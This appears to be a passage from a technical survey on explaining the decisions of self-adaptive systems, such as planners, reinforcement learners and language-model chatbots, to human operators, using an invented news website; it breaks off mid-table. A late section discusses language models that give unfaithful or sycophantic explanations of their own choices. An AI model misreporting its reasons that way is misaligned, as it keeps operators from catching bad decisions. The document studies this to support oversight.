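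| Score, image weight 3 | 3.1 | 3.05 | 2.8 |

The compromise costs 20 cents more than the average of the other two and is otherwise exactly halfway between them, so one of them will always score better. Yet an operator might well prefer the compromise, and the method of Sukkerd and colleagues can find it, for example by setting a target of one quarter of users without images. The operator would then see an attractive alternative but could not make the site choose it by adjusting the weights. A firm limit on the share of users without images would work, but the operator would not learn that from the explanation.

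Expected values can also hide rare failures. An average response time of 0.6 seconds can include a small chance of a complete outage. Two policies with the same averages look identical in the explanation, even if one occasionally fails badly.

Operators who find that they disagree with the planner's weights may also be unable to change them. Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser note in *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning* that most planning approaches are not designed to change attributes, priorities and trade-offs while the system runs. With such a planner, the operator can only override decisions one at a time.

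The model may also be wrong, and because the explanation uses predictions from the same model that produced the decision, an error affects both. If the real price of extra servers had fallen to $1 an hour, adding them would score 2.3 and the site should have done it, but the explanation would still list the price as $2. An operator who knows the current price would notice this mistake immediately, which is a good reason to give figures and not just a verdict. An error in the predicted response time is much harder to notice. The operator can check the prediction for dropping images against the live site, but can't check the prediction for extra servers because they were never added.

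Three attributes give at most three alternatives with a couple of drawbacks each, but ten attributes could give ten alternatives with up to nine drawbacks each, which is more than an operator is likely to read during an incident. In *Focusing on What Matters*, Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues report using dimensionality reduction, the family of techniques that includes principal component analysis, to direct decision-makers in three fields to whatever explains most of the variation in quality. This helps people get to know a system, but an attribute that hardly varies across all the policies could still have decided a particular choice. To explain a single decision, it is safer to rank the attributes by how much they contribute to the difference between the two options.

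Finally, the explanation may not cover the alternative the operator had in mind. Comparing the chosen plan with adding servers doesn't tell an operator why the system didn't restart the slow one. If restarting would be worse in every respect, a method limited to Pareto-optimal alternatives will never mention it, even though the operator doesn't know it is a bad idea. A sensible design would show the automatic contrast first, because it needs no typing, and then let the operator enter a different alternative.

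Some suggestions will lie outside the planner's model. For example, an operator may suggest shrinking the images instead of removing them, but the invented site has no tactic for that. Re-planning can't evaluate this suggestion, so the correct answer is that the site can't do it.

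## Explaining decisions made by online reinforcement learning

A planner can compute the option it rejected only because its developers have described what each action does. Developers often can't provide this description, because they may know that an extra server makes pages faster without knowing by how much, and they can't foresee every situation a live system will meet. Online reinforcement learning replaces the description with trial and error. The system takes an action on the running service, receives a numerical reward calculated from monitoring data, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time.

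In *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems*, Feit, Metzger and Pohl (2022) describe how online reinforcement learning fits into the MAPE-K loop. Choosing an action from the learned policy replaces both analysis and planning, and the policy replaces the knowledge. When an operator asks for the reason behind a decision, there is therefore no rule, goal model or plan to show them, only numbers.

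The most useful of these numbers are action values. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. Deep reinforcement learning estimates these values with a neural network, as DQN did for the drones. The network can handle continuous quantities such as response time, but nobody can work out the reasons for a decision from its weights.

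Suppose the news website now learns its policy, and every ten minutes chooses between dropping images, adding servers and doing nothing. In tonight's traffic, the learned values of these actions are 13, 10 and 0 (invented, like the site). Higher is better here, unlike in the earlier score, so the site drops the images. The operator can see that dropping images beats adding servers by 3, but can't tell what makes up the difference.

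The estimate of 10 for adding servers is still useful. It assumes that the site adds servers now, then goes back to following its policy, as it would after an override. But if the site has seldom added servers in traffic like tonight's, the estimate is based on very little experience.

Developers still have to write the reward function, and it usually mixes several goals. One example is the cloud controller in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (2026), which can add, remove or maintain capacity. Its reward favours efficient processor use and meeting service requirements, and penalises wasted resources, frequent scaling and instability. Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) point out in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* that a reward function that models reality too closely can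 slow learning. Developers may therefore have a reason to write one that differs from what the system's owners want.

### A policy that changes while it runs

After each action, a simple learner moves the action's value part of the way towards what it has just experienced. Leaving out the discount that most learners apply to future rewards, the rule is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of the next state − old value)

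Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and dropping the images at 20:10 goes badly, so that the reward and the value of the next state add up to −7. The value of dropping images falls from 13 to 13 + 0.2 × (−7 − 13) = 9. Adding servers still has a value of 10, so the site would add servers if it had the same traffic at 20:20.

If the operator asks at 20:20 why the site dropped its images, software that looks up the current values will report that adding servers is better, and the earlier decision will look like a malfunction. To explain that decision faithfully, the software has to store the values at the time of each decision. An operator who wants to predict what the site will do next needs the current values instead, so an explanation should state what time its values are from.

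The problem is broader with a neural network, because one update can change the values of many states. An update made during a quiet morning can therefore change what the site does in the evening.

The effects of actions can also change. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a company that replaces its machines with weaker, more energy-efficient ones, so adding a server helps less than before. A learner that rarely explores may keep its old estimate of that benefit for a long time. An explanation based on the old estimate would accurately describe why the learner chose to add a server but overstate how much doing so helps.

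Explanations are also least helpful early in learning. Metzger and colleagues intend theirs for use after the policy first stabilizes, which took about 22,575 steps in their test. A website that made one decision every ten minutes would need about five months to reach that point, unless its developers first trained the policy in a simulator.

### Choices made in order to learn

Many learners, like the drones in the ETeMoX tests, occasionally explore to check whether another action has become better. A common rule, ε-greedy, has the learner pick a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action it rates best. Developers often reduce ε as learning progresses.

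On the website, an ε of 0.05 would make about seven of the 144 decisions in a day random. A third of these would match the best-rated action, leaving about five decisions a day that go against the site's own ranking. An operator would waste time looking at traffic or prices to explain one of these five. The explanation should be something like "The site took no action this time, as a test; dropping images currently has a higher rating."

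Recording whether a decision was exploratory adds almost no overhead, because the code that makes the random draw already has the result. Tools such as ETeMoX would also no longer have to infer exploration afterwards.

Whether an action is exploratory also matters for overrides. The learner takes exploratory actions to improve its later decisions, even though it estimates that another action would probably be better now. An operator may accept five such actions on an ordinary day but none during a flood. A switch that suspends exploration would serve that operator better than reversing the actions one at a time.

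Policy-based methods learn a probability for each action and draw from those probabilities, so an action with a 30% chance is neither the top-rated action nor a random experiment. An explanation could at least include the probability.

### One learner for each goal

Feit and colleagues' technique, XRL-DINE, starts with reward decomposition, a method that Juozapaitis and colleagues had used to explain learners in 2019. It works in three steps:

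1. Developers split the reward function into parts, called reward channels, with one channel per goal.
2. A separate learner, or sub-agent, estimates the action values for each channel.
3. The system adds up the sub-agents' values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

The website could have one channel for readers, covering speed and images, and one for money. The totals of 13, 10 and 0 might then break down as follows, with relative values in brackets. XRL-DINE calculates these relative values by subtracting each sub-agent's worst value from all its values.

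| Action | Readers | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop images | 24 (14) | −11 (9) | 13 (23) |
| Add servers | 30 (20) | −20 (0) | 10 (20) |
| Do nothing | 10 (0) | −10 (10) | 0 (10) |

Adding servers is best for readers, but doing nothing is best financially, so the site has chosen an action that neither sub-agent ranks first. The relative values keep the same ranking and are easier to compare on a chart because none is negative.

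XRL-DINE can also describe a disagreement in a sentence. Its template names the best action for the overruled goal, then states that another action is currently more important for the goal that dominated the decision. The template could go wrong in this example if the dominant goal is the one with the largest relative value for the chosen action, which is readers, by 14 to 9. The operator would then read that adding servers is best for readers and that the site dropped the images for the readers' sake.

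The fault lies in comparing every action with the worst one. Subtracting the row for adding servers from the row for dropping images gives a better answer. Dropping images is 6 worse for readers but 9 better for money, so money decided between the two. Compared with doing nothing, dropping images is 14 better for readers and 1 worse for money. The site therefore acted to help its readers and chose the cheaper way to do it. The goal that explains the decision depends on which alternative the operator has in mind.

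Feit and colleagues suggest using minimal sufficient explanations for systems with many goals. Software ranks the sub-agents' values for the chosen action and adds them one by one until the total exceeds the value of the best alternative. For the website, the 14 from readers is less than the 20 for adding servers, so the explanation must also mention money.

The system acts on the sum of the sub-agents' values, so the breakdown shows what produced the decision. Developers would lose this advantage if they kept an existing learner and trained sub-agents only to explain it, because the sub-agents' values could favor a different action from the one the learner chose.

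Splitting the reward takes some care, because the values of channels that depend on each other are hard to interpret. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of a controller's reward function so that it returns a value and a short name for each component. Developers can automatically check that the components add up to the original reward, but they would still have to judge whether the names fit.

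Reward decomposition cannot reveal a goal that the reward leaves out, so the values in the readers' channel would look the same during the flood as on a football evening.

### Picking out the moments to explain

There are too many breakdowns to read, one for every step, so XRL-DINE selects some of them. It uses ideas from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Sequeira and Gervasio looked for unusual moments in a learner's history, such as exceptionally high or low rewards.

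One of their measures counts a learner as certain in a given state if it almost always takes the same action there. This is of little use for a learner that has settled down and follows its action values, because it nearly always takes the same action in the same state. Feit and colleagues look at the action values instead. They mark a decision when two conditions hold:

- For at least one goal, the values of the available actions differ by more than a threshold, ρ.
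- The system chose a different action from the one that this goal's sub-agent rates best.

Feit and colleagues used the term "Important Interaction" for a decision that mattered a great deal for some goal, but where the system did not choose the best action for that goal. Metzger and colleagues renamed it "Uncertain Action", which operators could easily misread. A decision can get this label even when one action scored far higher than the others, and a near tie can go unlabeled if the choice mattered little for every individual goal.

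The second kind of moment is a peak or trough in expected reward. The value of a state is the highest action value in it. The system is at a peak if every state it could reach next has a lower value than the current one, and in a trough if every one has a higher value. A second threshold, φ, filters out small differences. A peak could be a useful warning for an operator because, by the learner's estimates, expected reward will fall whatever the system does next.

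To find peaks and troughs, XRL-DINE has to predict the next state for each action, which the learner never does. For this, it trains another neural network on the learner's stored experience. An error in that network can produce a false warning even when the learner's values are sound.

Feit and colleagues counted the markers over 62,000 steps of a simulated web application. They could move the share of marked decisions from close to zero up to 100% by changing ρ, and developers can adjust both thresholds while the system runs. The filter can therefore limit how much people have to read, but the count doesn't show whether the marked decisions are the ones that deserve attention.

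A later toolkit, *IxDRL* (2023), also works while the learner is running. At each step, it scores several aspects of the learner's competence from −1 to 1, using only data up to that moment, to find cases a person should know about. One measure, incongruity, responds when a reward differs greatly from the one predicted from the learner's values. In the example above, this measure could reveal the weaker servers but not the flood.

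### What the dashboard shows

XRL-DINE presents all this on a screen arranged around a timeline:

1. Lines for the state of the system, such as traffic and the number of servers, rescaled to fit on one chart.
2. The reward received in each channel, with the peaks and troughs marked.
3. The actions that the system took.
4. The decisions that overruled a goal, in that goal's colour, with the action its sub-agent rated best.
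5. Stacked bars with each goal's contribution to each action, for whichever step the user selects.

Feit and colleagues demonstrated their explanation technique on SWIM, a simulated web application that resembles a news website. SWIM can add or remove servers and change the share of requests that receive optional content. The reward had three channels, weighted 4 for user satisfaction, 2 for revenue and 1 for running costs, and a small penalty for each change to the system discouraged frequent changes.

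In the episode described, the system went from ten servers to eight just as traffic was about to rise, then turned optional content off completely. An operator might well suspect a fault. The dashboard shows the trade-off behind these decisions, in which revenue fell while user satisfaction recovered and running costs improved. From the second step to the thirteenth, the revenue sub-agent rated adding servers best, but the system repeatedly chose other actions.

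At the thirteenth step the system made no change, although adding a server was a close second. User satisfaction contributed most to that choice, but without the small contribution from running costs, the system would have added a server. As on the news website, the largest contribution and the deciding one belonged to different goals. A user has to compare two stacks of bars to notice this.

Feit and colleagues wrote for developers, who can respond by changing the reward function. Operators usually can't, and the dashboard's five linked charts are a lot to read during a traffic spike. The fourth chart is probably the most useful to them, because it shows at a glance which goal is losing out and what would have served it better. Metzger and colleagues later tested the dashboard with 54 software engineers, but had no comparison group.

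The technique also needs action values, so it can't explain policy-based learners. It covers one learner at a time, although some systems contain several that affect each other. Slow tactics, such as adding a server, make the charts harder to interpret because the dashboard can show their cost well before any benefit.

Developers could also choose a learner that is easier to interpret from the start. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that deep learners give administrators no insight into what a system will do and why, and recommends learning classifier systems instead. These store their knowledge as if-then rules and update the rules responsible for an action when its reward arrives. An operator could then see the rules behind a decision, though there may be many and they would keep changing.

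### Situations in which the system would have acted differently

XRL-DINE keeps the situation fixed and compares actions. Counterfactual explanations of a learner instead look for a different situation in which the system would have chosen another action, such as "With a quarter less traffic, the site would have kept its images." Because these methods only need to query the policy for its action, they can work with learners that have no action values. EARL, a library from Gajcin and colleagues, offers four such methods.

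The first comes from Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*. Their illustration is a Pacman player that takes a detour to a pill. In an altered picture without the ghost, the player goes straight to the pill, so the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. The method produces such pictures as follows:

1. It runs the trained player and records each state with the action chosen. One action in five is random, so that the player gets into varied situations, but the method leaves those random choices out of the records.
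2. It sorts the states into groups by action.
3. It trains a neural network, the generator, to turn a state from one group into a convincing member of another while changing as little as possible. A second network judges whether the result looks real and estimates which action it would lead to.

Gajcin and colleagues adapted the method from pictures to the tables of figures that self-adaptive systems use.

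The second network only imitates the policy, so the generator can produce a situation in which the system would not change its decision. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) tested this in *RACCER* on two small grid-world games. Only 58% of the generated situations in one game and 46% in the other led to the intended action. For agents with a tenth of the training, the figures were 55% and 20%. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the method did poorly because Huber and colleagues had designed it for images. The drop with less training is still a bad sign for online learning, where the policy may be far from fully trained.

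Their own method, RACCER, finds situations by simulation. It starts from the present state, tries out sequences of actions, and keeps only those that end in a state where the policy really does choose the other action. Among these it prefers sequences with a low total of three penalties:

- **Reachability** counts the actions in the sequence. Two situations can look alike and still be many steps apart.
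- **Fidelity** is 1 minus the probability that the policy would take this path. An explanation should not depend on behaviour that the system hardly ever shows.
- **Stochastic uncertainty** is the share of repeated simulations in which the same sequence fails to end in the other decision.

Suppose a path on the website has two actions out of an allowed 20, so the first penalty is 0.1. If the policy would take those actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the path's probability is 0.72 and the second penalty is 0.28. If 7 of 10 simulations end with the site keeping its images, the third penalty is 0.3. With equal weights, the penalties total 0.68, and a path with a lower total would be a better explanation.

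EARL contains three variants. RACCER-HTS builds a tree of possible futures by repeatedly picking a promising state and adding the results of every action available there. RACCER-Advance also looks forward, but uses an evolutionary algorithm to improve a population of action sequences over many generations. An answer from either could be "If the site adds a server now, it will restore the images in twenty minutes."

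RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and searches for alternative past actions that would have led to a different decision now. For example, it could report, "Had the site added a server at 19:40, it would not have dropped its images at 20:10." Unlike the forward-looking answer, this explanation comes too late to help an operator decide what to do, but it can show that a reasonable decision followed from an earlier bad one, which is where the operator should have intervened.

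### The bike-sharing test

Gajcin and colleagues tested all four methods on their simulated bike-sharing network. The state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the bikes at each station. Each action moves up to ten bikes from one station to another. The reward subtracts 100 for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike moved.

They explained a policy that had finished training, so the test doesn't cover one that is still changing. From 306 states, they selected 100 in which the best and worst actions differed greatly.

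| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible situations | Features changed, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 82% | about 26 |
| RACCER-HTS | 191 s | 100% | about 12 |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 100% | about 22 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 100% | about 23 |

Each method produced an explanation for 99% of the states, but this was an easy test. Any situation in which the system would act differently counted, even if it would only move nine bikes instead of ten. Operators usually ask about a particular alternative, such as "why not add servers?" In the grid-world games, where each question named a specific alternative, RACCER found an answer in only 75% and 81% of cases. Most of the failures concerned actions that a well-trained player would never take in any situation it could reach. It is useful for operators to know that the system would never take an action,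 provided that the software can tell this apart from a failed search.

The 99% for GANterfactual-RL is also limited because Gajcin and colleagues did not measure how often its situations would change the decision. Its main problem in the games was generating situations that did not. A situation can be plausible, with no station holding more bikes than it has room for, but it does not explain the decision if the system would still make the same one.

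The number of changed features may be the most serious obstacle for an operator. Even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 features, and the pre-trained generator changed about 26. An operator can easily understand an explanation with a single change, such as "The site would have kept its images with less traffic", but would have to guess which of twelve changes mattered.

### Three minutes during a traffic spike

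The waiting times matter more in systems that make decisions more often. A 35-second wait is negligible on a bike-sharing network, where somebody has to load the bikes and drive them across town. On the news website, 191 seconds is about a third of the time between decisions. The data-mirroring network from the earlier experiments decides about once a second, so it would make about 35 more decisions before the fastest RACCER variant finished.

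All three variants would exceed the five-second limit in the website's explainability requirement. In Beyer and colleagues' terms, they suit post-action and forensic explanations. An operator on the loop who is worried about missing evacuation maps should restore the images first and read the explanation later. With an operator in the loop, the site would stay slow for three minutes while the operator waited for the explanation.

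The pre-trained generator is fast enough for any operator. But if the website kept learning during the 16 hours of preparation (just under 14, according to the results table), the generator would describe an old policy on its first day. Even with continuous retraining, it would be most of a day behind. RACCER consults the policy when the operator asks a question, so it starts up to date, though the software should freeze a copy of the policy during the search.

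RACCER is also a poor fit for online learning because it needs a simulator, and developers choose online learning when they don't know what the actions will do. If they had an accurate simulator, they could train the policy in it or use a planner. They could build one from the system's recorded experience, which XRL-DINE uses to predict the next state, but prediction errors would accumulate over a sequence of actions and lead to errors in the explanation.

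For an operator who has to act within seconds, stored action values with one column per goal are better than counterfactual searches. The values exist before the system acts, and the operator can compare two rows without running a search. Counterfactual searches are more useful in a later review, for finding out how far conditions would have to change before the system behaved differently.

The bike-sharing test had no human participants, which Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The earlier RACCER experiments did, but those participants predicted a player's moves in a grid-world game and had no live system to supervise or decisions to overrule.

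## Putting the reasons into words without distorting them

Stored scores and action values can be accurate and still be hard to read during a traffic spike. Software therefore has to turn them into sentences or charts, and it can distort the reasons along the way. Suppose the news website, using its original score, drops its images again, and the operator's screen shows this:

> To protect users from slow pages, the site has removed images for half of them.

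The sentence is fluent, and dropping the images does give faster pages than adding servers. But money mattered more, as halving one weight at a time shows:

| Change to the score | Drop images | Add servers | The site would |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.8 | Drop images |
| Half the weight on speed | 2.3 | 2.4 | Drop images |
| Half the weight on money | 2.1 | 1.8 | Add servers |

Speed did affect the choice, because without it the two options would tie. A fairer sentence would be "The site removed images for half its users mainly to save $2 an hour; pages are also 0.2 seconds faster than they would be with extra servers."

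### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing software, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what produced a decision, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. (Gajcin and colleagues instead use "plausible" for a situation that could really occur.) The sentence about slow pages is convincing but misleading. A log entry with both options' scores is faithful, though it may not convince anyone.

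*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model was right, and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. It is also a practical problem for oversight, because an explanation that makes every decision look sensible can't help an operator find the bad ones.

During the flood, an operator who believed the sentence would expect pages to slow down if the evacuation maps were restored. Because people need flood warnings quickly, the operator might leave the maps off, even though adding servers would restore them for $2 an hour with 0.2 seconds of extra delay. On a football evening, an operator who knows that pages are fast enough with extra servers would see no good reason to drop the images, and might overrule the decision without realising that the site's owners wanted to save money.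 The sentence could therefore lower the catch rate and raise the false-veto rate.

### Templates

Software fills a template's gaps from the planner's output or the log, so the same record always produces the same sentence. Developers can still make mistakes in the fixed words and in the rule for filling the gaps.

The sentence about slow pages could come from the template "To [goal], the site has [action]", with a rule that picks the first goal on which the chosen action does better. The action does better on both speed and money, but the rule picks speed because it comes first in the list. The sentence then presents a minor advantage as the reason for the action. XRL-DINE's template for disagreements between goals carries a similar risk, because the goal with the largest value may not be the one that determined the choice.

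Templates can also go out of date. If the website gained a tactic for shrinking images, a template that always named extra servers as the alternative might compare the decision with the wrong option.

Because there are few templates, developers can test each one on many recorded decisions. Software can check every figure in an explanation against the log. To check a stated reason, it can halve the weight of the concern named and score the options again, as in the table. A clear-cut decision may stay the same whichever weight is halved, so the software should also rank the concerns by how much they contribute to the difference between the options.

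### Charts and dashboards

A chart doesn't give the reason for a decision in words, so operators have to work it out themselves. If the chart shows only the score for dropping images, the bars for running cost and missing images are equally tall and, as with an importance ranking, operators can't tell which of the two favoured the decision. A chart of the differences between the two options would be better, with money and speed on one side and images on the other.

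Chart scales can also mislead operators. XRL-DINE's dashboard rescales traffic, the number of servers and other quantities to fit on one chart, which can make a small change in one look as large as a big change in another.

Software can check that the plotted values match the log, but developers have to test operators to find out whether they read the chart correctly. Developers could ask them which weight, if halved, would have reversed the decision, and compare their answers with the planner's output. Operators who choose the tallest bar will sometimes be wrong, even though every bar is accurate.

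### A chatbot for a learner's decisions

Templates and charts answer only the questions that developers expected. Metzger, Bartel and Laufer tried to remove this limit with Chat4XAI, described in *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023). It uses OpenAI's ChatGPT, a chatbot based on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People can ask Chat4XAI questions in their own words, without anyone first listing the possible questions and answers, as earlier dialogue systems required.

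Chat4XAI obtained the learner's reasons using XRL-DINE, which breaks action values down by goal, according to Ameur, Brik and Ksentini in *Leveraging LLMs to eXplain DRL Decisions for Transparent 6G Network Slicing*. Its question analyser first used the language model to determine whether the user wanted an explanation of one decision or of behaviour over time.

Metzger, Bartel and Laufer tested the fidelity and stability of ChatGPT's answers on an exemplar, a shared test system for research on adaptive services. An answer has fidelity if it matches the information behind it, and stability if it stays the same when someone repeats the question. An operator needs both, but neither measures whether people make better decisions after reading the answers. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so a company would have to repeat such tests on its own model and after every update.

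According to reports cited in the literature, explanations in words are easier for non-technical people to understand than charts, more efficient, and better at gaining acceptance and trust. Acceptance and trust are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a convincing but wrong explanation can gain them too.

Ameur and colleagues built a similar chatbot for a learner that decides which virtual networks to admit to a shared physical network. They objected that an unclear question could mislead Chat4XAI's analyser. On the news website, "Why do the images keep going?" could refer to tonight or to every busy evening, and an answer to the wrong question could still match the data. Their own chatbot instead has users follow a question template. Users state their role, and technical users also choose whether to have a single decision or a sequence of decisions explained.

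They also tried to reduce hallucination, in which a language model produces text that its input does not support. Their software gives the model targeted questions before the user's question, and it also uses a description of the network that experts prepared.

Later systems used language models for more tasks. *TalkToAgent*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues, divides the work among five language-model agents and chooses an explanation tool to suit the user's question. Users no longer have to know which tool they need, but the software may choose the wrong one.

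Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, used a language model to summarise a learner's whole policy. In a large user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to explanations that demonstrated the learner's behaviour, but people can prefer an unfaithful summary. The paper also reports that the summaries agreed closely with human analyses, which is better evidence of faithfulness, although people can misread a learner too. An operator deciding whether to restore the images would still need an explanation of that particular decision.

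### Checking what a language model writes

A chatbot's answer can be wrong because the explanation tool misdescribed the decision, or because the language model misreported the tool's output. *SimXAI* (2026) tests only for the second error, under the name "response-to-tool faithfulness". An answer passes if it preserves the information from the tool and adds no unsupported claims.

For the test, the researchers wrote out the correct tool outputs for 71 questions by hand, then judged whether each of the chatbot's responses was faithful. The questions were about predictive models and their data, but developers could test explanations of adaptation decisions in the same way, though they would need many more questions. Even if all 71 responses were faithful, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the website would give about six unfaithful explanations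 a day if it explained each of its 144 daily decisions.

According to *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, research on using language models to explain decision-making software is preliminary. In one example it cites, de Zarzà and colleagues used a language model to interpret the settings and errors of PID controllers, a common kind of feedback controller.

Another of its examples shows why expert approval is not enough. Liu and colleagues tested language models on finding and explaining anomalies in system logs. The average F1 score for detection was 0.412, the score a detector would get if 41% of its alarms were correct and it found 41% of the anomalies. Yet six experts, each with more than ten years' experience, gave the explanations an average of 4.42 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. Neither rating measures whether an explanation is faithful, and even an explanation of a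 false alarm can be readable.

The roadmap recommends giving the language model more of what the system computed at runtime, such as intermediate results. For the news website, that would mean giving it the scores of both options. A model that received only the traffic level and the chosen action would have to guess the reason, and an obvious guess would be that pages were slow.

Even with the right input, someone has to check the output. A second language model is a convenient judge, but *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* cites evidence that language models favour their own writing. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a good answer doesn't guarantee that later ones will be good.

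Comparing the numbers in an explanation with the log would miss the sentence about slow pages, because that sentence has no numbers. A stronger check would require the model to submit a short form with its answer, giving the action, the main alternative and the main reason. Software could compare the action and the alternative with the log, and test the reason by changing the weights. If the form failed these checks, the operator would see a template instead. The model could still fill in the form correctly and write something different in its answer, so it would be safer to generate the visible sentence from the form.

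At that point, the language model is mainly useful for interpreting unexpected questions, while templates supply the answers. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* describes a related arrangement as common in question-answering systems, with fixed rules for frequent questions and a language model for the rest. This arrangement also saves time, since language models can be slow. For the website, the screen should show the question as the software interpreted it, such as "Why did the site drop images at 20:10 instead of adding servers?", so that the operator can notice a misunderstanding before reading the answer.

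### When the language model is also the planner

All these checks depend on a record of how the system made its decision, and a language model that plans adaptations may not leave one. According to *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Nascimento and colleagues have investigated language models as analysers and planners. Sarda used them to respond to faults by changing the configuration and deployment of microservices, small programs that together make up a larger service.

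Suppose the news website replaced its score with a language model that read the traffic figures, the server prices and the owners' instructions, then chose an action. The operator would have no weights to halve and no score for the rejected option. The operator could ask the model for a reason, but it might write that it was protecting users from slow pages even if something else had determined its choice.

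Language models write text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If the model names the action before giving a reason, the written reason can't have produced the action. If it writes its reasoning first, that text can influence the action but may leave out other influences, such as the order of the tactics in its instructions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt a model's explanations of itself. A model produces them by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about that process. It may also hallucinate a reason or sycophantically agree with the user. An operator who asked "Was that to keep pages fast?" could get a yes even if the system had adapted for a different reason.

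However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped other models predict that model's behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

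These results suggest that self-explanations carry some information about how a model decides. But even for the best models, about two thirds of the wrong predictions remained wrong, and models rather than operators made the predictions. An explanation can also reveal a model's usual criteria without reporting what decided an unusual case. For example, a language model that normally protects page speed might give that as its reason even when it acted to save money. *From Plausible to Actionable* goes further and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations at all.

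A better language model may not solve the problem either. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching, which replaces parts of a model's internal state to see how they affect its output. It found that more plausible explanations also tended to be more faithful, but the researchers urged caution because their sample was small. Such a link could help a company choose between models, but it wouldn't show an operator which of the chosen model's explanations were false.

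The website's developers could test the stated reason by rerunning the language model with different inputs. Suppose the model dropped the images in 18 of 20 runs when extra servers cost $2 an hour, but in only 6 of 20 when they cost $1. If changing the predicted page speeds made no difference, an explanation based on speed would look doubtful. The test needs dozens of runs, so it is better suited to a later review than to deciding whether to override the action. It also shows only which inputs affected the action, not how the model weighed them.

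A safer design would let the language model suggest tactics and have a planner choose among them using an explicit score. The software could then explain the choice faithfully from the planner's record. It still couldn't explain why the language model hadn't suggested a better tactic, such as shrinking the images.

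## When an explanation is worth the operator's time

Even a faithful, well-worded explanation takes time to read. The news website makes 144 decisions a day, so an operator who spent a minute on each explanation would read for almost two and a half hours, mostly about decisions that needed no attention. In *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins*, Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues (2022) warn that frequent explanations can also annoy people, particularly if they have to confirm trivial decisions. A system that offers explanations unprompted therefore needs a way to choose which decisions to explain.

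### Explaining as a tactic

The planner itself can decide whether to give the operator an explanation. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) treats an explanation as a tactic in an adaptation strategy, just like adding a server. The planner includes the explanation only if that improves the expected utility of the whole system.

Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, describe an explanation by its content, effect and cost. On the news website, the content could be a single sentence or a table with the scores of both options. The effect is that the operator understands the decision better and can judge how much to trust it. The costs are delayed action and the risk that the operator judges badly. An explanation that takes no time to read can therefore still do harm, as the misleading sentence about slow pages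 could during the flood.

The operator in that paper is on the loop, so a good explanation should lead to better interventions. In *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020), the operator is in the loop and may have to make physical changes that software can't. A good explanation should make this operator more likely to do the job properly.

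### Putting the operator into the model

To compare explaining with staying silent, the planner needs a model that includes the operator. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) shows one way to build such a model for machines that a person and a controller share. It starts with one MDP for the machine under automatic control and another for the machine under human control. The two have the same states but can have different probabilities. A third MDP describes the operator, who pays either full attention or none. Combining the three gives a single MDP in which the operator's attention is part of the state, like the level of traffic on the website.

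Whether an explanation is worthwhile depends on the operator's knowledge as well as their attention. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022) reason in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* that an explanation can improve the operator's knowledge of the system, which may in turn improve their ability to override its decisions. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar assumption in the model for operators in the loop, where an explanation makes the operator more likely to perform a task successfully but delays the task because the operator needs time to understand the explanation.

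A probabilistic model checker can then compare the strategies. This program works through the states of a model and calculates the probability or expected cost of each outcome. Li and colleagues used a checker called PRISM for the operator on the loop. For the operator in the loop, they also used its extension PRISM-games, which handles stochastic games.

A stochastic game is like an MDP with more than one player. *Architectural Stability Reasoning using Self-Awareness Principles* (2019) describes a typical game for self-adaptive software, in which the players are the system and its environment, and only one of them can choose an action at each turn. An action's result may still be partly random. Because the system can't control the environment, the model treats it as an opponent. The model checker looks for the strategy that gives the system the best result when the environment makes the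 choices that are worst for the system.

### A news website under attack

Li and colleagues illustrate their approach to operators in the loop with an adaptive news website that may face denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers send a site so many requests that it can't serve its readers. According to Garlan and Schmerl, the decision to explain depends partly on the operator's capability and the resources needed to generate the explanation.

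The following example of such a choice uses invented numbers. Suppose the operator needs 5 minutes to set up a filter that blocks the attackers. If the filter is wrong, the disruption lasts until the attackers stop. A new operator gets it right 60% of the time, or 90% after spending 2 minutes on an explanation of which traffic looks suspicious and why. An experienced operator gets it right 90% of the time, or 92% with the explanation.

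| Operator | Attackers stop after | Expected disruption if the operator acts at once | Expected disruption if the operator reads first |
|---|---|---|---|
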